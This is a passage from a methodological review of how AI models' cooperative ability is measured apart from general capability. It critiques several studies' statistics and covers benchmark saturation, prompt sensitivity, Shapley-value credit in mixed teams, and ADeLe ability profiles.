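Kumar and colleagues' study has a similar problem. It treats 3,473 combinations of model, task, budget and other settings as separate observations, and its formula has no term for other differences between models. The game and capability scores vary only between the 41 models, and the analysis uses 11 such measures at once, so the uncertainty ranges are probably much too narrow. Kumar and colleagues also warn that some unmeasured capability could explain both good play and good reports, which is in tension with their conclusion that cooperation is distinct.

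### Worn-out questions and changeable prompts

A saturated benchmark, one on which most models score near the top, can make cooperation look separate from capability when it isn't, because the remaining differences between models are mostly noise. In one condition of *Capability Is Not Propensity*, for example, each of the seven models mentioned an average of 3.7 to 3.9 of the four groups. In another, the averages ranged from 2.7 to 3.7, which at least allows a comparison. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks because the best model barely beat the median one.

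Questions that a model saw in training cause a different error. The story of Sally's marble appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model can give the right answer from memory. New stories with the same logic would help if the researchers don't publish them.

Results also depend on the prompt. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, an older set of benchmark results whose prompts included a few solved examples. The rankings correlated at an average of 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but at only 0.25 on four where models had to write a short answer in an exact format. Prompts can also change how models cooperate. When Yadav and colleagues spelled out the best policy in the instructions, the models that had been bad at asking and submitting roughly doubled their results.

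A cooperation score describes a model together with its instructions. Researchers could test each model with a prompt that explains exactly how to cooperate and with one that only states the goal, which would roughly separate maximal from typical performance. They should also check whether the effect of the instructions carries over to other tasks. In the study by Kumar's group, telling models to think about the other players' minds made them play the games more cooperatively, but in the science teams it improved only the completeness of the reports.

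### Unfamiliar partners

Each team in Yadav's and Kumar's studies consisted entirely of copies of one model. Copies may coordinate well because they make the same guesses, but fail with a partner that guesses differently.

The predictions from Kumar's games were also inconsistent, even for these teams of copies. One game rewards everyone according to the lowest effort any player makes. Models that made more effort in this game wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete and lower in quality. Another game, in which players share a resource, came in versions with and without penalties for greed. In the version without penalties, a model one standard deviation greedier than average had a predicted quality score 0.65 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1. With penalties, the same difference lowered the predicted score by 0.52. Large opposite effects from two nearly identical games often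 mean that the analysis can't separate their effects.

A better test would assign models to mixed teams at random, as Weidmann and Deming did with people. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, then divides a team's result among its members. It averages what each member adds over every order in which the team could have formed. Here is an invented example:

| Team | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
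| A alone | 10 |
| B alone | 10 |
| C alone | 0 |
| A and B | 20 |
| A and C | 18 |
| B and C | 12 |
| A, B and C | 30 |

If the team forms in the order C, A, B, then C adds 0 tasks, A adds 18 and B adds 12. Averaging over all six orders gives A 14 tasks, B 11 and C 5. A and B are equally good alone, but A gets more credit because it works better with C, which completes no tasks alone. The Shapley value includes solo skill, so researchers would still have to subtract the part they could predict from each model's solo scores.

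Ten models can form 1,023 teams, so researchers usually estimate the value from a sample. Sampling is easier with AI than with people, because a model can join hundreds of teams without getting tired, and it won't learn from earlier teams if the researchers clear its memory.

### Ability profiles from task demands

Some researchers describe what each task requires, then infer a profile of abilities from the results. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Melting Pot contest, in which 23 teams entered agents for simulated social worlds. The organisers tested these agents alongside pre-programmed ones in 51 scenarios that the teams hadn't seen, and labelled each scenario with the skills it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention.

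The model predicts an agent's score on a scenario by multiplying seven figures, one for each such ability. Each figure is the agent's level of that ability if the scenario requires it, and a base chance if it doesn't. Suppose an agent has a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity of 0.60. Its predicted score is 0.95⁷, or 0.70, on a scenario that requires none of the seven abilities. On a scenario that requires only reciprocity, it is 0.95⁶ × 0.60, or 0.44. Software finds the ability values that best reproduce an agent's actual scores.

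The contest's highest-scoring entries stood out for their base chance, so they did best in scenarios that didn't require cooperation. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winning entry used hand-written rules for particular worlds. The contest was meant to find the best cooperators but partly rewarded something else, which the final scores alone wouldn't have revealed. However, the skill labels were crude. Some skills appeared in very few scenarios, and others always appeared together. The method also predicted scores poorly for several entries.

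*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. Its system, ADeLe, rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, including reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and "mind modelling and social cognition". A sudoku puzzle scores 0 on the social scale, the story of Sally's marble scores 4, and leading a negotiation between several parties who misjudge one another scores 5. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with those of five people. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, so adding other models to the study doesn't change it. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, the journal *Nature* published the work on 1 April 2026.

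The profiles predict well. On the accuracy index that Desai and colleagues used, where 0.5 is guessing, they scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. They are a much weaker measure of social skill. Only about 300 questions were suitable for estimating it, and all were text questions that involved no interaction with a partner. The method also uses any question on which no other demand is higher than the social one, so a question rated 4 for mind modelling and 4 for logic counts towards both abilities. A model that is good at logic can therefore earn a high social score. Consistent with this, models trained to reason at length did better on the social scale. Separating social skill from logic would take many questions that are socially hard but otherwise easy.

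*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* plotted ADeLe scores for 21 models by release date and found steady progress in every group of scales. We would expect this if one general capability drove all the scores, but separate abilities that improve together could produce the same pattern. The analysis included no Claude models and no questions above level 5, a level the best models have passed.

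### New models

The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis suits people better than AI because the population of models keeps changing. If all the models in a generation have an ability, or none do, their scores on it hardly vary and factor analysis finds no factor for it. One study of language models found three factors, another found one, and a third found two dimensions. Scales defined in advance don't change with the models tested, but researchers have to judge which abilities to include, and giving social skill its own scale isn't evidence that it is a separate ability.

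A result about cooperation needs checking on each new generation of models. Desai and colleagues split their models at October 2024 and found the same broad patterns in both groups. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different developers increasingly play competitive games alike but still differ in cooperation. If newer models repeat that pattern, cooperation would still distinguish models that have become too similar in general capability to tell apart.

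### Does a useful measure have to be separate?

Doctors give newborn babies an Apgar score, which adds up points for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. The five signs need not correlate, and nobody believes in an underlying Apgar ability, but the total helps show which babies need attention. Desai and colleagues mention the score as an exception to the rule that parts of a measure should agree. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue more broadly in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should ask how widely and reliably a model performs, without assuming a hidden trait behind it. On this view, a cooperation score could simply be a model's average result across many partners and tasks.

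This is a good argument for someone choosing a model for a team. But that person usually has capability scores already, so the checklist still has to improve on predictions made from those scores, and emotional intelligence tests mostly failed to make that kind of improvement.

A checklist total also depends on how its makers combine the parts. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses two methods to combine GPT-5's published scores on ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. A simple average gives 58 per cent, while a method that penalises uneven profiles gives 24 per cent, largely because the model scored zero on storing long-term memories. For cooperation, averaging the two automated conditions in Yadav's experiment gives o3 55 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 56 per cent. A developer who saw only these averages would miss that o3 was weak at sharing and Flash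 at asking, which need different remedies.

Some questions, such as whether cooperation needs its own research, also depend on whether cooperation is separate from general capability. To test this, researchers have to compare equally capable models and see if some reliably cooperate better than others.
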